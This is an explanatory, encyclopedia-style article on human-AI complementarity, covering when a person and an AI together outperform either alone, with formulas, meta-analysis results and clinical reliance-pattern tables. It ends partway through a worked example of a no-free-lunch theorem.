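# Human-AI complementarity: when people and AI together outperform either alone

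## What it means for a person and an AI to do better together

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system perform a task better together than either would alone. The question of whether they do arises wherever people consult a computer's judgment but keep a part in the decision, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic program or a student checks a proof with a chatbot. The hope for such partnerships dates back to at least 1960, when J. C. R. Licklider, an early theorist of computing, wrote of a symbiosis between people and machines. The stricter test of whether the pair outperforms both the person and the AI drew wide attention only after Bansal and colleagues published experiments in 2021.

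Complementarity is often confused with a weaker result, in which the team outperforms the person alone, whether or not it outperforms the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the weaker result "augmentation" and complementarity "synergy". Across the 106 experiments it pooled, teams on average outperformed the person alone but did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, scored higher alone. The paper also discusses work by Cabrera and colleagues that found both outcomes using the same experimental design. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, while people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, a large improvement that still left them below the AI. When classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, which is complementarity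 because the team outperformed both the person and the AI.

Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that this is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the person. The person can accept every answer the AI gives, but then it is unclear why the person takes part at all. Vaccaro and colleagues defend this weaker measure for cases where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, which makes the unaided person the right comparison.

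The stricter condition has a compact form. Let L stand for loss, the average error over a set of cases, which might be the share of wrong answers or the average distance between an estimated price and the true one. A team shows complementarity when

L(team) < min(L(person), L(AI)).

For complementarity, the team's loss must be lower than that of either the person or the AI alone, so matching the better of the two is not enough.

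### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 questions. A joint correctness table counts how their answers fall:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 5 |

The person scores 75 and the AI 80. Always picking the right answer when either of them had it would score 95, the highest possible score for any method that only chooses between their answers. The choice matters in the 35 cases where exactly one of them is right. Picking at random in those cases yields 17.5 right answers on average, for a total of 77.5. Random picking therefore produces augmentation, because it beats the person's 75, but it falls short of the AI's 80.

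To beat the AI, the team must choose correctly in more than 20 of the 35 disagreements. Accepting every AI answer scores 80. The score rises by one each time the person overrides a wrong answer with a right one, and falls by one each time they override a right answer. Someone who overrides ten times must therefore be right at least six times to beat the AI. The table has 15 cases where overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) is possible, and 20 where underreliance (rejecting it when it is right) is possible.

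Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two reasons a person and an AI may fail to do better together than either would alone. There may be no potential for improvement, because the AI is much more accurate or because both err on the same cases, or the person may miss that potential by relying on the AI at the wrong times. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a version of both problems. They gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions on knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items. Choosing between the human and AI answers by comparing their confidence raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

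### Differences in information and in capability

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a person can be right when the AI is wrong. The first is that they have different information. For example, a radiologist may have talked to the patient, while the program has only the scan. The second is that they have different capabilities, so they process the same evidence differently.

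Hemmer and colleagues also divide the room for improvement into two parts. In the table above, the better partner, the AI, makes 20 errors. Fifteen of these are "inherent" potential, because the person already has the right answer. The other five are "collaborative" potential, because neither has the answer and only an exchange between them could produce it. They imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant cancer and an AI that finds no cancer. By combining the patient's history with the regions of the scan that drove the AI's output, the two might reach a diagnosis of a benign tumour, which neither had proposed.

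In the first of two experiments on the sources of complementarity, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, as did a statistical model trained on location, size and numbers of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never received. The model's average error was $163,080. When participants without photographs worked with the model, the error was $160,095, too close to the model's to count as an improvement. With photographs, it fell to $148,009. Participants with photographs did much worse than the model when they worked alone, with an average error of $200,510, so a weaker partner can still contribute if it has something the stronger one lacks.

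The second experiment held information constant and varied capability. Participants classified 15 distorted images with one of two AIs, each wrong on about 27% of them. One AI had ordinary training, and the other, the complementary AI, had training that favoured images people find hard. Teams with the ordinary AI were wrong 24.7% of the time, compared with 14.6% for teams with the complementary AI. This is good evidence that it matters which images an AI gets wrong, apart from how many. It is weaker evidence for deploying such a system, because the complementary AI was less accurate on the full test set and the researchers selected images on which the two scored equally.

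In both experiments, the collaborative part of the effect was negative on average. The teams gained by adopting the better of two existing answers, but lost some of that gain by replacing answers that one partner had right or nearly right with worse ones.

### The choice of baseline

Whether a team shows complementarity depends on which human and AI baselines it is compared with. Xu and colleagues scored their human participants both as individuals and by majority vote. Over the whole test, individuals scored 43.5% and majorities 49.9%, both far below the AI. On a set of deception questions called Hidden Agenda, however, the AI scored 81.7%, which was higher than individuals (77.8%) but lower than the majority vote (83.3%). A team that scored 82.5% on those questions would show complementarity if the human baseline were individuals, but not if it were the majority vote.

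Averages can also mislead, because the average team can beat both the average person and the AI even when no team beats the better of its two members. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) sets out this problem formally. Suppose an AI scores 80. Half the people score 70 alone and copy the AI, so they reach 80. The other half score 85 alone and ignore it, so they stay at 85. The average person scores 77.5 alone and the average team scores 82.5, which is above the AI's score but below what the best people score alone. The paper therefore also derives a lower bound on how many individuals benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) directly measures the share of participants whose final accuracy exceeded both the accuracy of their own first answers and the AI's.

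A team's advantage over AI alone can disappear when a better model is released. If a team scores 85 with an AI that scores 80, and a newer model scores 90 alone, the old result is still true of the old pairing but gives no reason to prefer that team today. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises this point about the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, which predate frontier language models and mostly used systems that classify cases. People might also do better with the new model than with the old one, so researchers have to measure the person, the AI and the team again.

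### Measuring the ability to work with AI

Comparing averages also mixes up the difficulty of the questions, the person's own knowledge and the person's skill at using the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate these with item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. For a given person and question:

Alone: probability of a right answer = logistic(θ − β)

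With AI: probability of a right answer = logistic(κ − (β + γ))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and gives one half at zero. θ is a person's ability when working alone, and κ is their ability when working with the AI. β is the question's difficulty, and γ is the change in that difficulty when the AI is available. Because many people answer each question, some alone and some with the AI, the model can estimate θ and κ separately.

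The data came from 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone, then nine more in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both models from 2024. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised a person's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. (An earlier version, Riedl and Weidmann (2025), estimated the gains at 29 and 23.) Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person alone, so the gains by themselves show only augmentation. In the raw averages, each pairing also outperformed its stronger member working alone, which was GPT-4o in the first case and the person in the second.

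The study's more original finding is that people's ability to perform alone and their ability to perform with AI (κ) correlate at only 0.34. People who do best alone tend to do well with AI, but the rankings differ. It is uncertain how separate the two abilities are, because three questions are too few to measure anyone's solo ability well. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which still leaves a sizeable part of κ that solo ability does not predict. Participants whose messages took more account of what the AI could do and what information it had also did better with it, but had no clear advantage alone. That association is observational and might partly reflect a general skill at writing prompts.

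Riedl and Weidmann also looked at questions that the person and the AI would each probably miss. On these, people one standard deviation above average in the part of collaborative skill unrelated to solo ability exceeded the perfect-choice ceiling, an estimate of how often at least one partner would have been right, by 7 points. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.2 to 13.5 points, but the result suggests that conversation can help partners find answers that neither had at first. In contrast, when Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to 2021 data from Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply, teams did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

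### What the score leaves out

The formula contains losses and nothing else. It gives the same verdict to a team that removes one error in a thousand after a week's work and to one that halves the errors in a minute. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose to subtract the cost:

net gain = (loss of the better partner − loss of the team) − λ × cost

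The number λ is the least improvement an institution demands for each unit of resources, such as an hour of a person's time. Suppose a team makes 17 errors in 100 cases where the AI alone makes 20, and the person spends six hours on them. The team avoids three errors, or half an error per hour. An institution that requires one per hour should decline the arrangement, even though the team shows complementarity. If each error is very damaging, avoiding half an error per hour may be worthwhile. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly point out that including people may be worthwhile if they catch rare, disastrous errors, even if the AI performs better on average.

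A loss function also leaves out accountability. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines complementarity in the usual way but argues that people must sign off on consequential decisions, because an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm. On that view, a hospital could have good reason to keep a doctor in charge of a decision even when the doctor adds nothing to accuracy.

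The comparison requires solo scores, so it cannot cover tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude studies of such tasks, which may include some of the most useful collaborations. The joint correctness table records only the answers each partner gave separately, so a team that can work out a new answer could score above the table's ceiling of 95. The loss formula does count new answers, provided someone records the team's final decision.

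### Complementarity as evidence of a reliable process

Nobody can compute the complementarity score when making a decision, because it requires correct answers that aren't yet known. Ferrario and colleagues instead use past complementarity as evidence that a decision process is reliable. They start from reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. A patient who hears a diagnosis from a doctor using AI cannot check the diagnosis, but can ask whether this way of producing diagnoses is reliable. A history of complementarity is evidence that it is, because it supports the claim that the doctor or the AI alone would have been less reliable.

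Evidence of complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a team's output, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge. A person who always defers to a perfect AI is part of a perfectly reliable process, even though no team can outperform that AI. A person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time show complementarity if they reach 40% together, but no patient should trust the result. A relative score can show that the collaboration adds something, but whether the output deserves trust also depends on the absolute error rate. It depends too on factors that Ferrario and colleagues list separately, which are whether the task measures the right thing, whether accuracy holds up across groups of patients, and whether anyone monitors the process and trains the people in it.

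This makes complementarity a less demanding standard and, I think, a more usable one for the people who must act on a team's decisions. A good record is then evidence only about a particular task, AI and way of working, and it becomes weaker evidence when the software changes or different kinds of cases arrive.

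## What experiments find on average

One experiment can show complementarity only for its own task, AI and participants, so a general answer requires pooling many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They included the 74 that reported an original experiment, measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and gave the number of participants and enough detail to work out how much their scores varied. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of a system or measured several outcomes.

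### How the 2024 analysis pools results

The experiments score performance in different units, such as the share of right answers or the time taken. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations:

g ≈ (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation of scores

The full formula adds a correction for small samples. For measures where lower is better, such as errors, the sign is reversed, so a positive g always means the team did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scores 2.3 points below the baseline on average.

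Comparisons from the same experiment often share participants, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The analysis allows for this with a three-level model:

observed g = overall average + deviation of the experiment + deviation of the comparison within it + sampling error

On average, human-AI teams performed worse than the better partner alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They performed better than the person alone, with an effect size of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), and better than the worse partner alone, with an effect size of 1.14. The typical team therefore performed between its two members, and closer to the better one.

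The finding that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone is robust. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out any one comparison, experiment or paper, the average effect stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They also found no sign that journals had favoured papers reporting complementarity. The gain over the person alone is less secure, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished.

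### Which teams gained and which lost

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The table gives the average g against the better partner for the main groups.

| Group | Comparisons | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
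| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI's explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation shown | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

In a decision task, the participant chooses among set options or gives a number. In a creation task, the participant produces something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average for creation tasks is positive, but its interval includes zero, so these 34 comparisons do not establish complementarity. The average is still higher for creation tasks than for decision tasks, and the difference is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI does well, whereas in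 most of the decision tasks the human and the AI each made the whole decision.

Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no detectable difference. Many researchers had focused on these features, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommended that the field give them less attention.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference to the team's performance. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, for example, the team did worse than the AI on the hotel reviews, where the AI was better alone, but beat both partners on the bird images, where the person was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

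The results also fit a simpler explanation, that complementarity depended on how participants compared with the AI at the start. With the AI's help, participants gained 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, so the AI helped more on the task where the team failed to show complementarity. But participants started 18 points behind the AI on the reviews and had to close that gap to outperform it, whereas any gain was enough on the birds because they started ahead.

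Across the whole collection, AI also improved people's performance on average, both where the person was better alone and where the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues modeled these two groups separately. Where the person was better alone, the team's gain over the person, who was also the better partner, was 0.39. Where the AI was better alone, the team's gain over the person was 0.73, but it fell 0.53 short of the AI. The negative result arises because a stronger AI is harder to outperform and leaves fewer errors for a person to correct.

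That does not excuse the shortfall, because participants could have matched a stronger AI by accepting all of its answers.

### How far the average can be trusted

The average effect of −0.23 does not reliably predict how a particular team will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences between comparisons, and the rest is sampling error. They put the variance of the true effects at 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is nearly five times the size of the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly four in ten are above zero. Similarly, in the raw results, the team outperformed its better member in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons from decision tasks scored by accuracy.

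The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI alone outperformed the person alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons. Giving equal weight to the group where the AI was better (−0.54) and the group where the person was better (+0.46) would bring the average to about −0.04. This rough calculation suggests that much of the overall deficit comes from studying tasks on which the AI was better than the person.

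A referee raised this kind of selection before publication, in a report published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee mainly objected that averages miss the reason for keeping people involved in high-stakes work, which is to guard against rare errors, and argued that an error rate of even 0.1% can be crippling in software. The version under review covered only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues dropped those experiments, expanded the review to 74 papers and listed five that had found complementarity. They also recommended scores that weight errors by how serious they are. In doing so they conceded the point about rare errors but did not resolve it, because the pooled figures still rest on the performance measures that each experiment reported.

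The paper originally used the term "weak synergy" for teams that beat the person alone. Another referee objected that, by that standard, people also have synergy with Google and Photoshop, and Vaccaro and colleagues changed the term to "augmentation".

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the average is weak evidence about other ways of combining people and AI. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their four comparisons averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

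Finally, the systems are old, and some experiments used simple statistical models or only simulated an AI. Teams with simple models averaged −0.59, while teams with deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI, averaged −0.02. Results also rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, although the 2023 figure is not distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of slow progress, but it may equally reflect changes in the tasks studied.

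### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can only learn when to trust an AI if they find out when it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the same 74 papers could find this out. Only 10 papers included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer, usually after every case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and all 370 comparisons came from artificial laboratory or online settings.

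Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. The differences were largest where the AI also explained its output:

| Comparisons | Average g against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

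When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. People who never learn whether the AI's answers were right cannot discover that persuasive explanations sometimes accompany wrong answers. If they are right, Vaccaro and colleagues found no effect of explanations because they averaged over cases with and without feedback, in which explanations work differently.

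The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so the data do not establish complementarity even in the most favourable group, which contains only 24 comparisons from four papers. When there are explanations, feedback makes a large estimated difference of 0.60, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.94.

More seriously, none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that varied only feedback. Berger and colleagues compared different experiments, so those with feedback may have had better results for some other reason, such as easier tasks or more evenly matched partners. They repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effect did not change. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it cannot rule out a combination of features or one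 that nobody recorded.

Most of the papers reported only average performance over a whole session, which could hide learning if people improved towards the end. Berger and colleagues found three datasets with results for each case, in which participants gradually came to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals about its performance. This is direct evidence of learning but not of complementarity, which also requires people to learn which of the AI's answers to reject.

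Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Jessica Hullman and colleagues that some experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. Poor results in such experiments are weak evidence about human judgment. But feedback at work may be late, unreliable or missing, so experiments that provide the right answer after every case could overstate how well people would learn there.

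### Generative AI

Most of this evidence concerns systems that classify cases or predict numbers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) ran a new analysis of only generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. They built AI agents that search for papers, decide which to include, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears. By October 26, 2026, the analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the 2024 analysis.

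The results are similar to the earlier ones. Teams outperformed the person alone by g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Where experiments also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced this shortfall to 0.20. The intervals for the 2024 and 2026 analyses overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but the results suggest that the switch to generative AI has not eliminated it.

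Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. Most published experiments on working with generative AI therefore cannot show complementarity. The 171 comparisons come from 54 experiments, which may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well.

The 2026 analysis again found that AI improved people's performance most when the AI was the stronger partner. Two other findings differ from those of the 2024 analysis. Teams did better, including in comparison with the better partner alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone (augmentation), but this does not show that they help a team outperform its AI. Vaccaro and colleagues present both findings as leads for future experiments. They tested many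 features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one feature often share others.

The pooled score also combines different kinds of outcomes, including accuracy, creative quality and speed. An AI alone can usually finish a task faster than a person who must read and revise its output, so a comparison of speed can count against a team even when the team's work is better.

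Using AI agents to conduct the analysis introduces another source of error. *AutoAnalysis* used OpenAI models to select papers and extract results, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to check samples of 30 papers at each stage. Claude's decisions matched 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of those made after reading the full paper. It found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or participant numbers. The researchers also checked samples of 30 themselves. These checks make widespread errors in the extracted numbers unlikely, but the samples are too small to show how many eligible papers the system missed. The analysis's results also lag behind the newest models because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and experiments take time to run and publish.

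### Creative work

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a positive average for creation tasks, so they recommended more research on creative work with generative AI. Much of the research since then has measured only augmentation, the gain over people working alone. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people working with AI produced more creative results than people working alone, with a g of 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53). *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a larger analysis of 44 studies, found a gain of 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81), but with signs of publication bias.

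Both analyses found that people with less expertise gained more. In the studies that Holzner and colleagues pooled, laypeople gained 0.65, while academics and business professionals showed no detectable gain. This matches the pattern in decision tasks, where AI most improves the performance of people who do worse than it does.

Neither analysis pooled direct comparisons between the team and the AI alone. Holzner and colleagues compared the AI alone with people alone and found almost no difference (g = −0.05, −0.26 to 0.16). *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?*, which pooled 17 studies, also found no significant difference. These results do not establish that the team outperforms the AI, even though people with AI are more creative than people alone.

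That inference is fragile because the two comparisons come largely from different studies, with different tasks and participants. It also depends on whether the figures are corrected for publication bias. Holzner and colleagues found signs of this bias in the comparison between AI and people, and a standard correction changed the result from −0.05 to 0.36 in favour of the AI. The team would outperform the AI by about 0.3 on the uncorrected figures, but would do slightly worse than the AI on the corrected ones. Experiments that test people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same creative task would provide more reliable evidence than either calculation.

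Scores for individual creativity also don't capture how ideas tend to become more alike when many people use AI for the same task. Holzner and colleagues estimated a large loss of diversity (−0.86), but from only six comparisons in four studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer later pooled 61 comparisons from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) and found a small but statistically significant loss. The loss was greater when the task restricted the range of suitable ideas than when it was open-ended. A company that asks a hundred employees to develop product ideas with AI could therefore receive better ideas on average, but fewer distinct ones.

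## Conditions under which a combination can beat both members

A team's score differs from the AI's only because of cases where one of them is right and the other is wrong. Cases where both are right count equally towards both scores, and cases where both are wrong count towards neither. Subtracting one score from the other therefore gives an identity that holds for any task with right and wrong answers:

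team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases (AI wrong, team right) − share of cases (AI right, team wrong).

The same subtraction works for the person:

team's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases (person wrong, team right) − share of cases (person right, team wrong).

Complementarity requires the team to be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, it is enough to check that the team beats the AI.

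Suppose the AI in the earlier example improves, so that the joint correctness table becomes:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 5 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 5 |

The person still scores 75, and choosing perfectly between the two members' answers would still score 95, but the AI now scores 90 instead of 80. To beat the AI, the team must choose correctly in at least 21 of the 25 disagreements (84%). With the weaker AI, it needed only 21 of 35 (60%).

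Suppose the person overrides the stronger AI in a share t of the five cases where only the person is right, and in a share f of the 20 where only the AI is right. The team's gain over the AI is 5t − 20f, which is positive only if t is more than four times f. With the weaker AI, the gain was 15t − 20f, so t only had to be more than a third larger than f. The person therefore needs better judgment about when to override a stronger AI, even if their own accuracy has not changed.

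Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people and AI on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have scored 78.0%. A team could have beaten Sonnet by choosing correctly in just over 55% of these disagreements. These figures favour combining the two partly because the researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. Even so, automatic rules for choosing between the answers gained almost nothing. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, scored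 on average 0.3 points below the better partner.

### Reliance patterns and the dominance trap

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, break the identity into parts. They mark the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision as right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight "reliance patterns". The last two columns below show how one case of each pattern changes the team's score relative to the AI's and the person's.

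| Pattern | Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Relative to AI | Relative to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | +1 | +1 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | −1 | 0 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 0 | +1 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | +1 | 0 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | −1 | −1 |
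| 111 | right | right | right | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the columns gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for complementarity, where P is the share of cases with a pattern:

P(101) + P(001) > P(010) + P(110)

P(011) + P(001) > P(100) + P(110)

If the team always keeps an answer that both partners gave, patterns 001 and 110 never occur and the conditions become simpler. The first, which Campagner and colleagues call human correction, is that P(101) must exceed P(010), meaning that final decisions that follow the person against the AI are right more often than wrong. The second, algorithmic correction, is that P(011) must exceed P(100), which is the same requirement for decisions that follow the AI against the person. When the AI is more accurate alone, human correction is enough for the team to beat both members. These conditions restate the definition of complementarity, so researchers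 can use them to check whether it occurred but not to learn how to produce it.

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Study | Person | AI | Team | Right overrides (101) | Wrong overrides (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
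| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Three of the seven show complementarity, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four the AI was more accurate, and clinicians overrode it wrongly more often than rightly. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting its mistakes.

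Their counts suggest that the main problem in the four failures was underreliance on the AI rather than a loss of willingness to correct it. Clinicians who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer only 9% to 15% of the time. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time. In the colorectal study, which does show complementarity, clinicians gave up right answers more often (36%) but kept wrong ones much less often (23%).

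In both the colitis and the inflammatory lesion studies, clinicians kept about 66% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The team beat both partners on colitis, where the clinicians were better alone, but narrowly failed to do so on lesions, where the AI was better. Teams may therefore struggle to beat a more accurate AI largely because, the more accurate it is, the more often a person who sticks with a first answer is rejecting a right one. Seven datasets are too few to settle this, and five of them used a simulated AI, whose errors may not resemble those of a real system.

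### Fixed weights

A team does not have to choose one answer outright. It can also give each partner some weight. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model this by sorting cases into types, such as clear and blurred scans. For cases of type i, the person alone has an average loss hᵢ and the AI a loss aᵢ. The team's loss lies somewhere between them, depending on the weight wᵢ that it gives the person:

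team's loss on type i = wᵢhᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)aᵢ

If the weight is the same for every type of case, the team's overall loss is the same weighted average of the person's overall loss, H, and the AI's, A. An average of two numbers cannot be lower than both, so a fixed weight never produces complementarity in this model. Complementarity is also impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type.

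A weight that varies can succeed, as in this example from Donahue and colleagues, in which doctors grade the severity of a disease and the two types of case are equally common:

| | Person's loss | AI's loss | Weight on person | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With a weight of 0.5 on both types, the team's loss would be 0.625, worse than the AI's. The team beats the AI here because it gives the person more weight where the person is better. When the AI is the better partner overall, the exact condition is

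covariance of w and (a − h) > (H − A) × average weight on the person.

The left side measures how closely the person's weight follows the person's advantage over the AI. The right side is the loss added by giving any weight to the weaker partner. In the example the two sides are 0.175 and 0.125, and the difference, 0.05, is the team's advantage over the AI. Donahue and colleagues also give a version with the same weights and average losses but less variation between types. The person's losses are 1 and 0.5, and the AI's are 0.35 and 0.65. The covariance on the left side falls to 0.10 while the right side stays at 0.125, so the team does slightly worse than the AI. The weights are sensible in both versions, but the partners differ enough for the team to beat the AI only in the original.

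The result about fixed weights depends on the assumption that the team's loss on each type lies between the partners' losses. That is reasonable when a team chooses between answers, but it can fail when a team averages numbers. If a house is worth $300,000, and the person says $280,000 while the AI says $320,000, their average is exactly right although each was $20,000 off. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, shows that under squared error a weighted average can beat a benchmark that takes the better of the two answers for each case. A rule that picks one of the two answers can never beat that benchmark, but it can still show complementarity, which requires only that the team beat whichever partner is better overall.

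### The no-free-lunch theorem

Varying the weight given to each partner requires some sign of who is more likely to be right, and the obvious candidate is each partner's confidence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that even perfectly calibrated confidence does not guarantee that the combination will beat both members.

Peng and colleagues consider two or more agents who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each agent is calibrated, so the answer is yes in 70% of the cases to which an agent gives a probability of 0.7. Alone, an agent answers yes if its probability is above one half and no if it is below. A collaboration strategy is a deterministic rule that chooses yes or no based only on the agents' probabilities. A strategy is "reliable" if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate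 as the least accurate agent. It is "non-collaborative" if it gives the same agent's answer whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (If that agent's probability is exactly one half, the strategy must always break the tie in the same way.) They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

The bar is very low, since a reliable strategy only has to match the worst agent. Yet any rule that really combines the agents' judgments will sometimes fall below it. An example with 24 patients, built in the same way as the proof, shows how:

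| Patients | Has the disease | Person's probability | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | yes | 0.4 | 1 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | no | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.4 |
| 7 | yes | 0.7 | 1 |

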